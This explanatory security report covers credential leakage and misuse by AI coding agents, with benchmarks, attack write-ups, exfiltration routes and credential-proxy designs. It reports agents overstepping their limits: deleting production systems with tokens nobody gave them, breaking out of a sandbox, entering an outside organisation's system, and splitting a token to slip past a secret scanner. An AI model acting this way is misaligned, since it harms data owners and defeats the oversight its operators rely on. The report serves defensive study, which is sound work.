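To measure leaks, Niu and colleagues put made-up credentials, each containing a unique marker, into ordinary configuration files. After the agent finished a task, a program searched for the markers in nine places, including the agent's reply, outgoing messages, memory, log files and workspace files. This let them detect leaks by matching text, without using another model to judge.

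The most relevant part of SafeClawArena is a group of 146 tasks about credentials crossing a boundary they should not cross. In a typical one, the user asks the agent to read the project's environment file, summarise the configuration in an online document and email the link to a colleague. The agent may copy the database password into both the document and the email. (The online services are simulated, so nothing really leaves.)

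The table gives the attack success rate for these tasks and the share leaked, which is the average proportion of the planted secrets that got out, with more weight for database passwords and cloud keys than for ordinary application tokens. The share leaked is one minus the published security score. The table omits NemoClaw's attack success rates, which were within about four points of OpenClaw's.

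| Model | OpenClaw: attack success | OpenClaw: share leaked | SeClaw: attack success | SeClaw: share leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 60.3% | 68% | 30.1% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 57% | 14.4% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.5% | 65% | 50.0% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.2% | 42% | 41.1% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.2% | 33% | 17.1% | 6% |

On OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 had an attack success rate of only 8.2%, yet a third of the secrets leaked. Even if every successful attack had exposed every secret in its task, those attacks would account for only about 8 of the 33 percentage points. Most of the leakage must therefore have happened in tasks that did not count as successful attacks. Logging may account for much of this, because the log records the arguments of every tool call, however careful the model's reply is.

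On SeClaw, Opus had a higher attack success rate but leaked far less, and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed in the same directions. Both models therefore look worse at protecting credentials on SeClaw when judged by attack success, but better when judged by the amount leaked. The amount leaked seems the more useful measure for a persistent workspace, since a partial copy of the team's secrets in a log can still include the cloud key.

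The results are better evidence that agents spread secrets than that attackers get them, because neither column measures theft. In some tasks, the user asks to see everything in the configuration, and the agent shows it. That puts a copy of the secrets in the transcript, but no outsider receives it.

SeClaw's defences also moved some leaks to new places. On OpenClaw, a model that has to send a notification writes it as free text and can leave the credential out. SeClaw uses a structured tool with a field for the message body, and Niu and colleagues found that some models filled this field with the real credential. Results varied most on the log tasks. On SeClaw, which keeps fuller records, Gemini 3 Flash leaked a weighted 97% of the secrets in these tasks, while Opus leaked 9%. A more detailed log helps someone investigate an attack, but it may also give the next attacker more information.

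### Agents that fetch secrets on request

The user in MemHarmBench is honest. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, a different group, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), tested what happens when the request itself is an attack. They gave OpenClaw and five products based on it 205 attack instructions covering 13 stages of a break-in. Three stages matter most here: credential access, which includes searching shell history for passwords; exfiltration, which means sending data out; and persistence, which means leaving something behind, such as a changed startup file.

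| Product | Where it runs | Credential access (of 14) | Exfiltration (of 15) | Persistence (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini | User's computer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5 | User's computer | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| QClaw | User's computer | 12 | 12 | 5 |
| AutoClaw | User's computer | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| KimiClaw | Cloud | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| ArkClaw | Cloud | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| MaxClaw | Cloud | 1 | 0 | 0 |

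QClaw, a desktop assistant from the Chinese company Tencent, carried out 85.7% of the credential-access instructions and 80% of the exfiltration instructions, but only 25% of the persistence ones. The cloud products, which are more like the team's container, carried out a much smaller share of the credential-access and exfiltration instructions.

That doesn't mean cloud agents are safer. The products used different models (QClaw ran Claude Sonnet 4, which is now old), and the two OpenClaw rows show how much the model can matter. KimiClaw also has a keyword filter that blocks messages mentioning sensitive paths such as `/etc/passwd`. This would lower its score when the tester types the attack, but the filter might not check instructions that the agent reads in a bug report.

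Some of the successes are also less serious than the term "credential access" suggests. MaxClaw's example is opening a file that contains no password and only shows whether the account has used administrator rights. But OpenClaw's successes included printing a private SSH key in full.

These results show what some agents will do when they receive an instruction they take to be the user's. In the running example, only the team gives the agent instructions, so the results don't predict how often a stranger would obtain the cloud key.

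### Leaving through services the container may use

To steal a secret, an attacker has to get it somewhere they can read it, such as a server they own. A team can block that route with egress control, which limits the outside addresses a container may contact. But a useful coding agent needs access to some outside services, and many of the permitted ones accept text or files from anyone with an account. An agent that can push code, send email or write to a shared document can leak a secret through any of them. If the agent puts the secret in a public pull request, the attacker can read it without an account.

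Secrets can leave a container through traffic that doesn't look like an upload, such as a domain name system (DNS) lookup. To find a server's address, the container sends the server's name to DNS, and that name can contain data. Wang, Gao and colleagues included this method in their exfiltration tests, and it worked on QClaw and ArkClaw. A rule that inspects only web traffic would miss it.

In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects. The malicious code searched developers' machines for secrets, partly by using AI tools already installed there, and uploaded what it found to public repositories in the victims' own GitHub accounts. A rule that allowed GitHub and blocked unknown servers would not have stopped the upload. Taking the repositories down could not delete the copies that other people had downloaded, so victims still had to revoke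 their keys.

An attacker can send secrets to the model provider's own platform. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* describes a laboratory test by the security company Darktrace. Darktrace assumed that an attacker had already broken into a developer's Linux machine and found the user's Claude credentials. It used the credentials to create a memory store, a set of text files kept on Anthropic's platform so that agents can remember things between sessions.

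The store had three files. Claude Code processes on the victim's machine used one file to report that they were running, another to get their next job and the third to record the results. A system service there kept starting new Claude Code processes with confirmation prompts switched off. The operator could write each job in plain English and leave the model to work out the commands.

In a Darktrace simulation, an agent used nine jobs to map a company network, find a password, match it to an account and download a 1 GB file. The agent split the file into three pieces and uploaded them to Anthropic's file storage. After setup, all the jobs and results went through the address that Claude Code normally uses to reach its model, so a list of permitted addresses would have allowed them.

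Darktrace used no vulnerability in Anthropic's platform, and it told Anthropic about the test before publishing. It had not seen the technique in real attacks. Darktrace's Chief AI Officer, Tim Bazalgette, told Help Net Security that a standard API key can reach memory stores but credentials from an OAuth sign-in, where the user logs in and the service issues a token, cannot. He thought an attacker could also take over an OAuth session, though with more difficulty. Darktrace tested only Anthropic's platform. Memory stores are specific to it, but OpenAI has a similar service for uploading files.

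The test ran on an ordinary computer, and how far its results apply to a container depends on where the harness runs. If the harness runs inside the container, the container needs access to the model provider and may hold a key for it. If the harness runs outside, the team can keep that key out of the container and perhaps block the provider's address too.

Attackers already target model keys outside the laboratory. JetStream Security (2026) reported that a copy of a Claude website tricked people into installing malware while they were trying to update Anthropic's command-line tools. The malware stole their API keys for language models, and only 3 of 93 antivirus products flagged it on May 7, 2026. This is a single advisory from a company that works in the area and, unlike Darktrace, JetStream doesn't describe anyone using the stolen keys. Teams that see a stolen model key mainly as a billing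 risk should still reconsider what the key can reach.

### Keys that the platform supplies

A container that stores no cloud key can still leak a token, because any program in it may be able to request one from the metadata service. *Double Agents*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a test of this on Vertex AI Agent Engine, Google's service for hosting agents (covered by The Hacker News in March 2026). Unit 42 deployed its own agent with a malicious tool. Whenever someone called the agent, the tool requested the agent's credentials from the metadata service and returned them.

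These credentials belonged to an account that Google had created for the service and given default permissions. Unit 42 used them to read all the data in the customer project's storage. The credentials also gave access to private Google software images and to files about how the agent had been deployed. The token's scopes included Gmail, Calendar and Drive, but the account lacked the separate permissions needed to read anything there.

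Unit 42's test shows how much a single compromised tool could reach. If the team's agent ran with defaults like these, a bad package could read storage unrelated to the team's code. Unit 42 wrote the malicious tool itself, so the test does not show that a prompt injection would have obtained the token.

XM Cyber, another security company, demonstrated a related attack using the same default account. The attack required the ability to change an agent in the project. XM Cyber hid a remote shell in a currency converter and obtained a token with access to the agents' stored memories and session records. An attacker could use the token to search old conversations for secrets. Its permissions covered every operation on memories, so the attacker could presumably also plant instructions for later conversations.

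Google responded to Unit 42 by documenting how Vertex AI uses these accounts. It has since changed the deployment process, so the original code may no longer work. Google also recommended that customers replace the default account with their own, with only the permissions the agent needs. Unit 42 doesn't report that Google reduced the default permissions. Google confirmed that other controls prevent the account from altering the production images; such changes would have put other customers at risk.

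Google Cloud now offers an "Agent Identity" that it says ties access tokens to the agent's own certificate, so a thief who copies only the token should not be able to use it elsewhere. Malicious code still running inside the agent's environment could presumably use the token there.

Google also has a detector for agents that fetch such tokens, but it rates these findings as low severity by default, according to Google Cloud's *AI Agent Anomalous Access to Metadata Service*. That is understandable, because ordinary cloud programs fetch tokens all the time. But in Unit 42's test, the same request gave the malicious tool access to the customer's storage, and a busy security team might not look at a low-severity alert for days.

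## What goes wrong when nobody is attacking?

The team's agent can do serious damage without an attacker. Suppose a test deployment fails, and the agent tries to delete the test environment so that it can build a clean one. If it deletes the production environment, which customers use, by mistake, it does so with a cloud key that the team meant it to use.

Suppose instead that the cloud key doesn't permit the deletion. The agent searches the disk, finds a credential that a developer saved there weeks ago, and uses that. Nobody gave the agent this credential for the task or authorised what the agent did with it.

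Thursday's session might then start with a half-deleted environment, a rebuild job that is still running, and a notes file in which production is labeled "the test environment". The agent could make things worse even by working sensibly, because its information is wrong. A cloud key with narrower permissions would have limited Wednesday's mistake, and removing the saved sign-in would have prevented the agent from finding it, but neither step would correct the note.

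### The right key and the wrong action

In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system that customers use. The Financial Times reported two months later that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours. According to The Decoder, the newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter. Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change. But it was working with its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*.

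Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". By its account, the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. No customer asked about it. Amazon traced the problem to a misconfigured role and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. It has since required peer review for production access.

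Both accounts include a permission that was too broad, so they conflict less than the headlines suggest. Amazon's post doesn't mention the deletion. The accounts differ on how long the interruption lasted and whether there was another one. OODA Loop's *Multiple AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* repeats the original report's quote from a senior AWS employee, who counted at least two production outages and called them "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the claim of a second AWS outage is entirely false.

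Amazon also told the newspaper that AI tools were involved only by coincidence. Gizmodo objected that although a person could have made the same error, an agent made it. That is fair, but a single incident can't show that an engineer with the same role would have been less likely to make the error.

Anthropic saw a similar overreach internally. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* discusses several episodes with early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected users. In one, someone asked the model to end a single evaluation job, and it ended all of them, which its permissions evidently allowed.

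### Keys that nobody gave the agent

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software car-rental businesses use for reservations and payments. The AI Incident Database lists the agent as Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. According to a post by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, which Financial Express reproduces at length in *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when a credential didn't match. It searched for another, found a token in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to delete a storage volume on Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could delete data.

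Railway confirmed the central facts in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which says the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine. The token had account scope, the broadest kind, which covers every project in every workspace the account belongs to. Railway already offered narrower tokens, but its process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Users who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the older API the agent called deleted volumes immediately. That API also made the backups look unavailable, which may be why Crane thought they were gone too. Railway recovered all the data and now applies the 48-hour delay to API deletions too.

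This happened on a developer's own machine, not in a cloud container. But a container that keeps its files offers the same opportunity.

Much of the press coverage focused on the agent's "confession", in which it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* was right to advise readers to be sceptical of details that came from the chatbot. When a model explains an earlier action, it writes a plausible account that may not match the actual cause. The request that Railway received is much better evidence of what happened.

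In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an unrelated organisation's system while attempting a security exercise. According to SecurityWeek, the model disabled its own target by giving it a network address that another machine was using, then tried to abandon the exercise but couldn't because of a flaw in the set-up. It found a route to the open internet and reached the organisation's system, where it used a stored password to become an administrator, collected more credentials and changed account settings. The session ended only when the model had used up its computing allowance. Anthropic, which disclosed the incident, says the model believed the system was part of the exercise. If so, a rule against attacking outsiders would not have helped much, because the model didn't think it was attacking an outsider.

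### How often models reach for credentials

The *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and safety test results, describes early versions that searched for credentials through `/proc`, where Linux exposes information about running programs. In several cases they obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including ones for messaging services, source control and Anthropic's API. They found some of these by inspecting running processes, so deleting key files from the workspace would not have protected them all.

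The card gives no rate for credential use alone. The nearest figures come from Anthropic's monitoring. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an independent summary of the card, reports that this monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. The monitoring also found unauthorised data transfers in fewer than 0.0002%. These rates are low, but an agent produces a response at nearly every step. If the team's agent produced 500 responses a day, a rate of 0.01% would mean one circumvention every 20 days. The true rate is lower than 0.01% by an unknown amount, or could be higher if the monitoring missed some circumventions.

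Anthropic also tests how often a model takes destructive actions. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, failed 25.0% of the time, and the final Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of the time. In separate tests in Claude Code, testers wrote the start of the model's response themselves, a technique called prefilling. Mythos Preview then acted destructively 18% to 25% of the time, compared with 40% to 48% for Opus 4.6. A persistent workspace also makes the agent continue from a position it didn't choose in this session, although nothing is prefilled. The 0.8% rate is therefore probably too low for an agent that resumes in the middle of an earlier mistake.

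Anthropic's system card for the later Claude Mythos 5 places the model slightly behind Mythos Preview on alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developer intends). Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Anthropic concludes from the model's internal activity that it is aware of transgressing when it does so. A clearer warning in the prompt may therefore help little, at least in those cases.

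### An agent that keeps trying

An agent may keep trying after its request is refused. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a model the company built to work alone for very long periods. When this model ran into a restriction, it often looked for a way past it, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

In one evaluation, the model had to improve the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post results only to the company's Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which were to open a pull request on GitHub. The sandbox blocked access to GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a vulnerability, used it to get out, and opened the pull request.

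The contest's organisers had written ordinary instructions for contributors, not an attack, but these overrode what the user wanted, much as a prompt injection would. A team that scans its workspace for malicious text would find nothing wrong with such a file. OpenAI quickly closed the agent's unauthorised pull request, but other contestants had already seen it. Several later record entries cite it, including one by another agent, Claude Opus 4.7.

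In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and tried to recover them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and had its code join them at runtime, so that the scanner never read the complete token. It said in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner. OpenAI doesn't explain where the token came from. Tools that look for secrets by their format work well against carelessness, but poorly against a model that is trying to get a token through.

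OpenAI suspended internal use of the model. It then built tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, which it had found to be a weakness, and added a monitor that reviews a session as a whole and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be minor. It has published no rates, so outsiders can't tell how common the behaviour was before or after the changes.

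### Leftovers that mislead the next session

Two of those minor misses began with the state of the machine. In one, a computing resource that had been running earlier was missing. The model explored, logged in to other machines under its owner's name, and tried but failed to reach other employees' machines. In the other, stuck search processes had made every command hang. The model tried to kill every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out before it ran. In the team's container, the same command could have ended a colleague's job or an unfinished backup.

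Work left over from earlier sessions often causes problems. An agent in a later session can't easily tell an abandoned server, like those Mastouri and colleagues found, from one that is in use. A half-finished change is even harder to recognize. If Monday's agent renames a database column and the container stops before the agent updates the code, Tuesday's agent will see a fault that it could fix by updating the code or by changing the column name back, and the wrong fix might pass the tests.

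*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Zhaohui Wang, 2026) studies what gets left behind in the harness, the software around the model. Many harnesses find a tool by its name. One agent might register a tool called `normalize_data` that writes dates with the year first. If another agent later calls it expecting the month first, the log shows a successful call, but the analysis that follows is wrong.

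Wang's term for a leftover of this kind is a persistent semantic entity. It has three parts: a name that points to some behaviour, an event that activates it, and a way for its effects to spread to other tasks, agents or sessions. To measure the harm, Wang defines a contamination rate,

ρ = P[f_c(x) ≠ f_0(x)]

where f_0(x) is the model's output for input x from a clean state and f_c(x) is its output from a contaminated one. In the main tests, a separate language model judged whether each answer reflected the content that Wang had planted.

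All 20 models in the main comparison were susceptible, at rates from 20% to 100%, with a median of 70%. The kind of task mattered as much as the model. The same planted content affected 98.9% of security analyses but only 27.8% of code recommendations. When Wang switched off the naming mechanism, contamination fell to zero, but this result is partly built into the experiment, because the content entered through the name.

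Wang also tested whether contamination wears off, running ten trials on Llama-3.1-8B for each scenario and turn. The table gives the share of answers that showed the planted content.

| Planted content | Immediately | After 10 turns |
|---|---|---|
| A preference, such as always recommending one programming language | 100% | 100% |
| An instruction | 100% | 100% |
| A style of signing off | 90% | 10% |
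| A false fact that contradicts common knowledge | 0% | 0% |

The bottom row seems to contradict Xie and colleagues, who had most success with false facts. The facts were probably different in kind. Wang's example is that Lyon is the capital of France, which most models know to be false, whereas a model can't check from memory which of the team's environments is production. (Two coding models in Wang's tests kept repeating even the obvious falsehoods.)

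Contaminated work can still look finished. Over 6,000 runs, active leftovers shifted the output by about 5% on average, while the share of tasks completed stayed between 74.4% and 74.7% with or without them. Contamination also spread between agents, rising from 40% at the start of a four-agent chain to 75% at the end. A hard reset removed only a third of the drift in the output, though Wang tried it just nine times.

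This evidence is weaker than one might expect from the number of runs. Wang planted the contamination in artificial tasks. Wang also withdrew several statistics from earlier versions, some because they could not be reproduced from the released data. Most of the models are now old, and the ten turns belong to one conversation, so the table doesn't measure what persists overnight. The study shows how a leftover can mislead a later run, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary work produces such leftovers.

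Agents can also share state when their operator believes they are separate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had exchanged messages and files. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now tests its containment by having its strongest models try to contact agents they should be isolated from.

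### Ordinary access failures, or something new?

Amazon's explanation partly fits nearly every incident here, because each agent had access that someone should have withheld. The companies also responded largely as they would have to a human error. AWS added peer review, and Railway made deletions reversible. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI reduced standing privileges and removed potentially vulnerable shared services after the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On Amazon's explanation, the existing advice about permissions applies to agents as it does to other users.

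Railway points out that its service treated the agent's request exactly as it would have treated one from a deployment script. But a script would never have got that far, because it stops when its credential fails instead of searching unrelated files for a better one. A person might search, but Abdelwahab argues that a person knows what "production" means to the business and tends to ask for help after a mistake, while an agent carries on. An overly broad token can sit in a file for years without causing harm if only scripts with fixed commands use it. When an agent works in the same workspace, the safe assumption is that it will find the token.

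It is less clear whether more capable models have such failures more often. The fall from 25.0% to 0.8% in Anthropic's test of destructive actions is strong evidence that a more capable model can be more careful. But OpenAI's long-running model caused problems that its predecessors had avoided by giving up. Operators also give better models more work. If an agent faced more than about 31 times as many risky situations as its predecessor, total failures would rise even with an improvement as large as Anthropic's.

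Amazon's retail business offers limited evidence about the total. It had four high-severity incidents in one week of March 2026, including six hours in which shoppers could not check out, according to Fortune (2026). Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes an internal note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a recent trend of incidents and described safeguards for new uses of the technology as "not yet fully established". The note casts some doubt on the claim that AI's part in the Kiro outage was a coincidence. But AI-assisted changes include code that people reviewed and released themselves, and the note named other factors too. Nobody has published a comparison of how often agents and engineers cause damage when they do the same work with the same permissions, which would settle the matter.

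The case that capable agents make failures more serious is stronger. According to an independent *Overview* of Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic argues that the model misbehaves less often than its predecessors, but that its abilities make the consequences worse when it does. In the NanoGPT episode, for example, the sandbox had the same hole when earlier models used it, but it contained them because they stopped looking for one.

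The Kiro outage looks mostly like an access failure, while the PocketOS deletion needed both a badly scoped token and an agent that searched for it. For a script, the example team can check the permissions that its commands use, but for an agent it has to consider every permission the agent could reach from the container, including those from the developer's forgotten sign-in.

Watching the agent more closely would help, but OpenAI's experience suggests that alerts may come too late. The company aims to raise one within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, while the agent at PocketOS did its damage in nine seconds. OpenAI's expanded monitoring also adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

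## Can an agent use a key without holding it?

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database found a working token in a file. If a credential proxy had held the token, the agent would have found only a placeholder. But the deletion would still have gone through if the proxy had added the real token to every request to Railway.

A well-built proxy therefore comes close to preventing a key from being copied, but it does little to prevent the key's misuse unless someone also decides which requests the proxy should refuse.

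### One request, step by step

Suppose the team puts its repository token behind a proxy and asks the agent to open a pull request on GitHub. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes how this works in sandboxes on a developer's own computer. Docker's cloud sandboxes need a separate setup.

1. The container's `GH_TOKEN` variable holds a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`. The agent's command copies it into the `Authorization` header of a request to `api.github.com`, just as it would copy a real token.
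2. The request goes to the proxy instead of straight to GitHub. HTTPS encrypts it, so the proxy answers with its own certificate for GitHub's address, which the container accepts because its settings list the proxy's certificates as trusted. The proxy can then read and change the request.
3. The proxy looks up the destination. Docker's list for GitHub has six addresses, including `api.github.com`.
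4. The proxy fetches the real token from the computer's keychain and overwrites the header with it.
5. Over a second encrypted connection, the proxy forwards the request to GitHub, and it passes the reply back to the container.

ZenML's *Credential proxy*, a tutorial with working code, lets readers check on a small scale that an agent can use a key without holding it. An agent requests a page from a private wiki without a token, the proxy's log shows that the proxy added an `Authorization` header, and the wiki returns the page. A search of the agent's environment variables for the wiki token finds nothing. If the agent contacts the wiki directly, the wiki refuses the request.

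For services that don't fit its standard method, Docker offers an experimental variant that gives each secret its own random placeholder. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real secret only in chosen headers of HTTPS requests to chosen hosts. If the placeholder is sent in a request body or to any other host, it stays unchanged, and the recipient can't use it elsewhere.

Giving the agent a placeholder instead of the real key helps a lot with the stray copies that a persistent workspace collects, because transcripts, notes and snapshots then contain the placeholder. The team can also replace the real token in one place, and Docker's running sandboxes pick up the new one without a restart.

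The real key is still stored somewhere, and that place becomes a target. On a Linux machine without a keychain, Docker stores the key in a file, and any process that can read the file can take the key. Docker can also get a key by running a command on the host (the computer outside the sandbox). If that command relied on a helper script in the workspace, the agent could edit the script, and the host would run the edited version the next time it needed the key. Docker therefore tells users to keep such scripts outside any folder the sandbox can write to.

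This method may not work for the team's cloud key. A GitHub token is sent in the request, so a proxy can insert it. With AWS's standard access keys, a program uses the secret to compute a signature for each request and never sends the secret. A proxy that only replaces text in a header can't produce that signature, so the team would need one that can sign requests.

Docker already has something similar for SSH, a protocol that developers use to log in to servers and push code. The private key stays on the host, and programs in the sandbox can request signatures from a forwarded helper but can't read or copy the key.

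### Keys that are gone before the agent starts

Some keys are needed only while the container is being prepared, such as the setup secrets that Codex removes before the agent starts work. Once a key is removed, a hijacked agent can neither copy it nor use it through a proxy, so removal protects better than a proxy alone.

But this works only for keys that the agent doesn't need after setup. The team's agent pushes code every day, so its repository token must remain available. During setup, a raw key is also exposed to every install script that runs. A setup script might save the key in a package manager's configuration file, where the agent would find it later. Since Codex caches container state, that file could also appear in other tasks.

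A proxy can cover that weak point. In Docker, a kit (a packaged agent configuration) can declare a credential for the installation phase only. The proxy adds the key to requests during installation and stops before the agent launches. However, a kit that appears to have an installation-only key may not have one. If the agent needs any credential for the same domain while it works, the proxy keeps adding credentials there, even if the two credentials belong to services with different names. And if a kit declares one service for both phases, the settings for the working phase apply to both.

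### The confused deputy

Suppose the stranger's line is in the notes file again, and the repository token is behind a proxy. If the line told the agent to send the stranger the token, the agent could send only the word `proxy-managed`. But the attack could still work if the line told the agent to make the team's private repository public. The agent would send that request to an approved address, the proxy would add the token, and GitHub would make the change if the token permitted it.

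Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who doesn't have that authority. In the classic example, a compiler has permission to write to its owner's billing file. A user without that permission names the file as the place to save the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrites the billing data. The user never gains the compiler's permission, just as the stranger never obtains the token.

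The agent and the proxy are both deputies here. The model might at least detect that publishing a private repository is unusual during a bug fix, but the proxy only applies its matching rules. ZenML acknowledges that in its own demonstration, the proxy adds the key to any call to an allowed host, whatever the path or method. A malicious package could therefore bypass the model and send its own request through the proxy.

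ZenML suggests limiting the proxy to particular hosts, paths and methods, or giving each agent its own rules. According to release notes from Docker (2026), its network rules can match the path and query parameters of a web address as well as the host. With rules like these, the team could let the agent open pull requests but block requests to change a repository's visibility.

Path rules can't distinguish a push to a test branch from a push to the main branch when Git pushes over HTTPS. Both use the same path and method, and the branch name is in the request body. A proxy would have to parse Git's protocol to tell them apart, so it is usually easier to set that limit at GitHub, through the token's scope or the repository's own rules.

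A hijacked agent might also use the borrowed key to set up access that bypasses the proxy. GitHub lets an administrator add a deploy key, an SSH key that opens a single repository. The stranger could put the public half of such a key in the injected instruction and keep the private half. If the token had enough permission, the agent could register the public half, and the stranger could then access the repository from anywhere. No secret would have left the container, and replacing the team's original token wouldn't end the stranger's access.

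### Replies that contain the key

Even with a proxy, the real key can reach the container if a service sends it back in a reply. Some services, for example, repeat a request's headers in error messages. The agent could then read the key, and the harness would save it in the transcript.

When Docker's proxy has inserted a secret of the experimental, custom kind, it checks the reply for the key and masks it, in its original form and in three common encodings. It also rejects partial replies, probably because a key could be split between two pieces. Docker says the filter can't guarantee secrecy. It doesn't inspect WebSocket messages, which travel over a connection that stays open, and it can miss a key that a service has divided between separate fields.

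The filter doesn't cover keys for Docker's built-in services, such as GitHub and OpenAI. That may be reasonable if those services never send a key back, but it relies on them for protection. For any other service, the team should check whether any page on an approved host returns request headers in its response, because a hijacked agent could look for one.

Services sometimes return a credential by design, such as the token from an OAuth sign-in. Docker's proxy normally keeps that token and passes a placeholder to the container, but a kit's author can switch this off with a "passthrough" setting, which lets the real token into the sandbox.

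### Permitted hosts and the data that leaves through them

Keeping the key outside the container does not protect the data that the key unlocks. The agent can read private code through the proxy and then send it somewhere else, so the team also needs egress control.

The Nx attack showed that data can leave through GitHub. One of the six addresses in Docker's list is `gist.github.com`, where users publish short files. With a suitable token, a hijacked agent could post the team's code there under the team's account, where the attacker could read it.

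The protection also depends on how the proxy inserts the key. Suppose the stranger's instruction includes a token for the stranger's own GitHub account, so that the agent can upload code to a private repository there. A proxy that overwrites the header would replace the stranger's token with the team's, and GitHub should refuse the upload because the team has no access to that repository. A proxy that only replaces placeholders would let the stranger's token through.

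Egress control can also have gaps below the level of web requests. Lutra Security's *Docker Sandboxes network egress allowlist bypass via unfiltered DNS resolution* (2026) reproduces a flaw notice that Docker published in June. Docker's list of permitted addresses covered web traffic, but the sandbox would look up any domain name, which left open the DNS route that worked on QClaw.

### Anthropic's vault, and what surrounded it

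Anthropic rebuilt Managed Agents to separate credentials from the code an agent runs. *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, by the blogger hi120ki, says the first version put everything in one container, so an injected instruction to read the environment variables was enough to get the tokens. Anthropic then moved the harness out of the container. Its engineering blog, as quoted by Pluto Security, says the aim was to make tokens "never reachable from the sandbox where Claude's generated code runs".

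In Anthropic's version, released as a public beta in April 2026, operators store tokens in a vault, and the programming interface never returns them. When operators start a session, they name the vaults it may use. The agent reaches outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. When it calls an MCP tool, a proxy outside the container finds the token that matches the server's address and adds it to the call.

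Pluto Security reports that vault secrets never entered the container and concludes that prompt injection can't steal them, however sophisticated the attack. That goes slightly too far, because an MCP server could still repeat a token in its reply, and Pluto doesn't report testing for that. Pluto is right in its more modest conclusion that an attacker who takes over the agent can misuse its tools but can't simply take the tokens.

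The repository token is a more doubtful case. According to hi120ki, Managed Agents uses this token to clone the repository when the container starts and embeds it in the "local git remote", the saved address that Git pushes to. The agent can then push without handling the token. But Git keeps remote addresses in an ordinary configuration file inside the repository, so any program in the container can read the token if it is part of the address, but not if the address points to a proxy that adds the token. hi120ki concludes that code in the container has no way to reach credentials, which would be true only with such a proxy. A team can check by running `git remote -v`, though if the token is in the address, the command will copy it into the transcript.

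The network controls worked well in Pluto's tests. The container couldn't look up domain names itself, a firewall blocked direct connections, and the platform's proxy checked each request for the signed token that Pluto had found in the container. Pluto also couldn't reach the metadata service, the route that Unit 42 used to get credentials on Google's platform.

The default network setting was unrestricted. An operator who followed Anthropic's quickstart guide got an agent that could contact almost any address (hi120ki mentions a safety blocklist) and run all eight built-in tools, including the shell, without asking for approval. The vault would have protected the operator's tokens, but the agent could have sent any file in the container to an outside server. Pluto Security calls limiting the network the most effective single change an operator can make.

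Even then, the container could reach more addresses than the operator had chosen. Pluto allowed only GitHub's programming interface, but that signed token listed six more addresses that the platform had added, including Anthropic's own interface and `sentry.io`, an error-reporting service. Pluto accepts that the platform needs some of these but points out that an attacker could read the list to learn where data can be sent. The token also contained the organisation's identifier and was valid for four hours.

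Outsiders can open accounts with both Anthropic and Sentry. In Darktrace's test, data left through Anthropic's file storage. An attacker might try the same here by putting their own Anthropic key in an injected instruction. Success would depend on whether the proxy checks whose key a request carries. Pluto doesn't report testing this.

The defaults were stricter for MCP tools, the ones that use vault tokens, and a person had to approve each call. This addresses the confused deputy problem as long as the person reads the requests. Operators can also set the rule for each tool. In hi120ki's example, the agent can read pages in the note-taking service Notion freely, needs approval to create one, and can never delete any.

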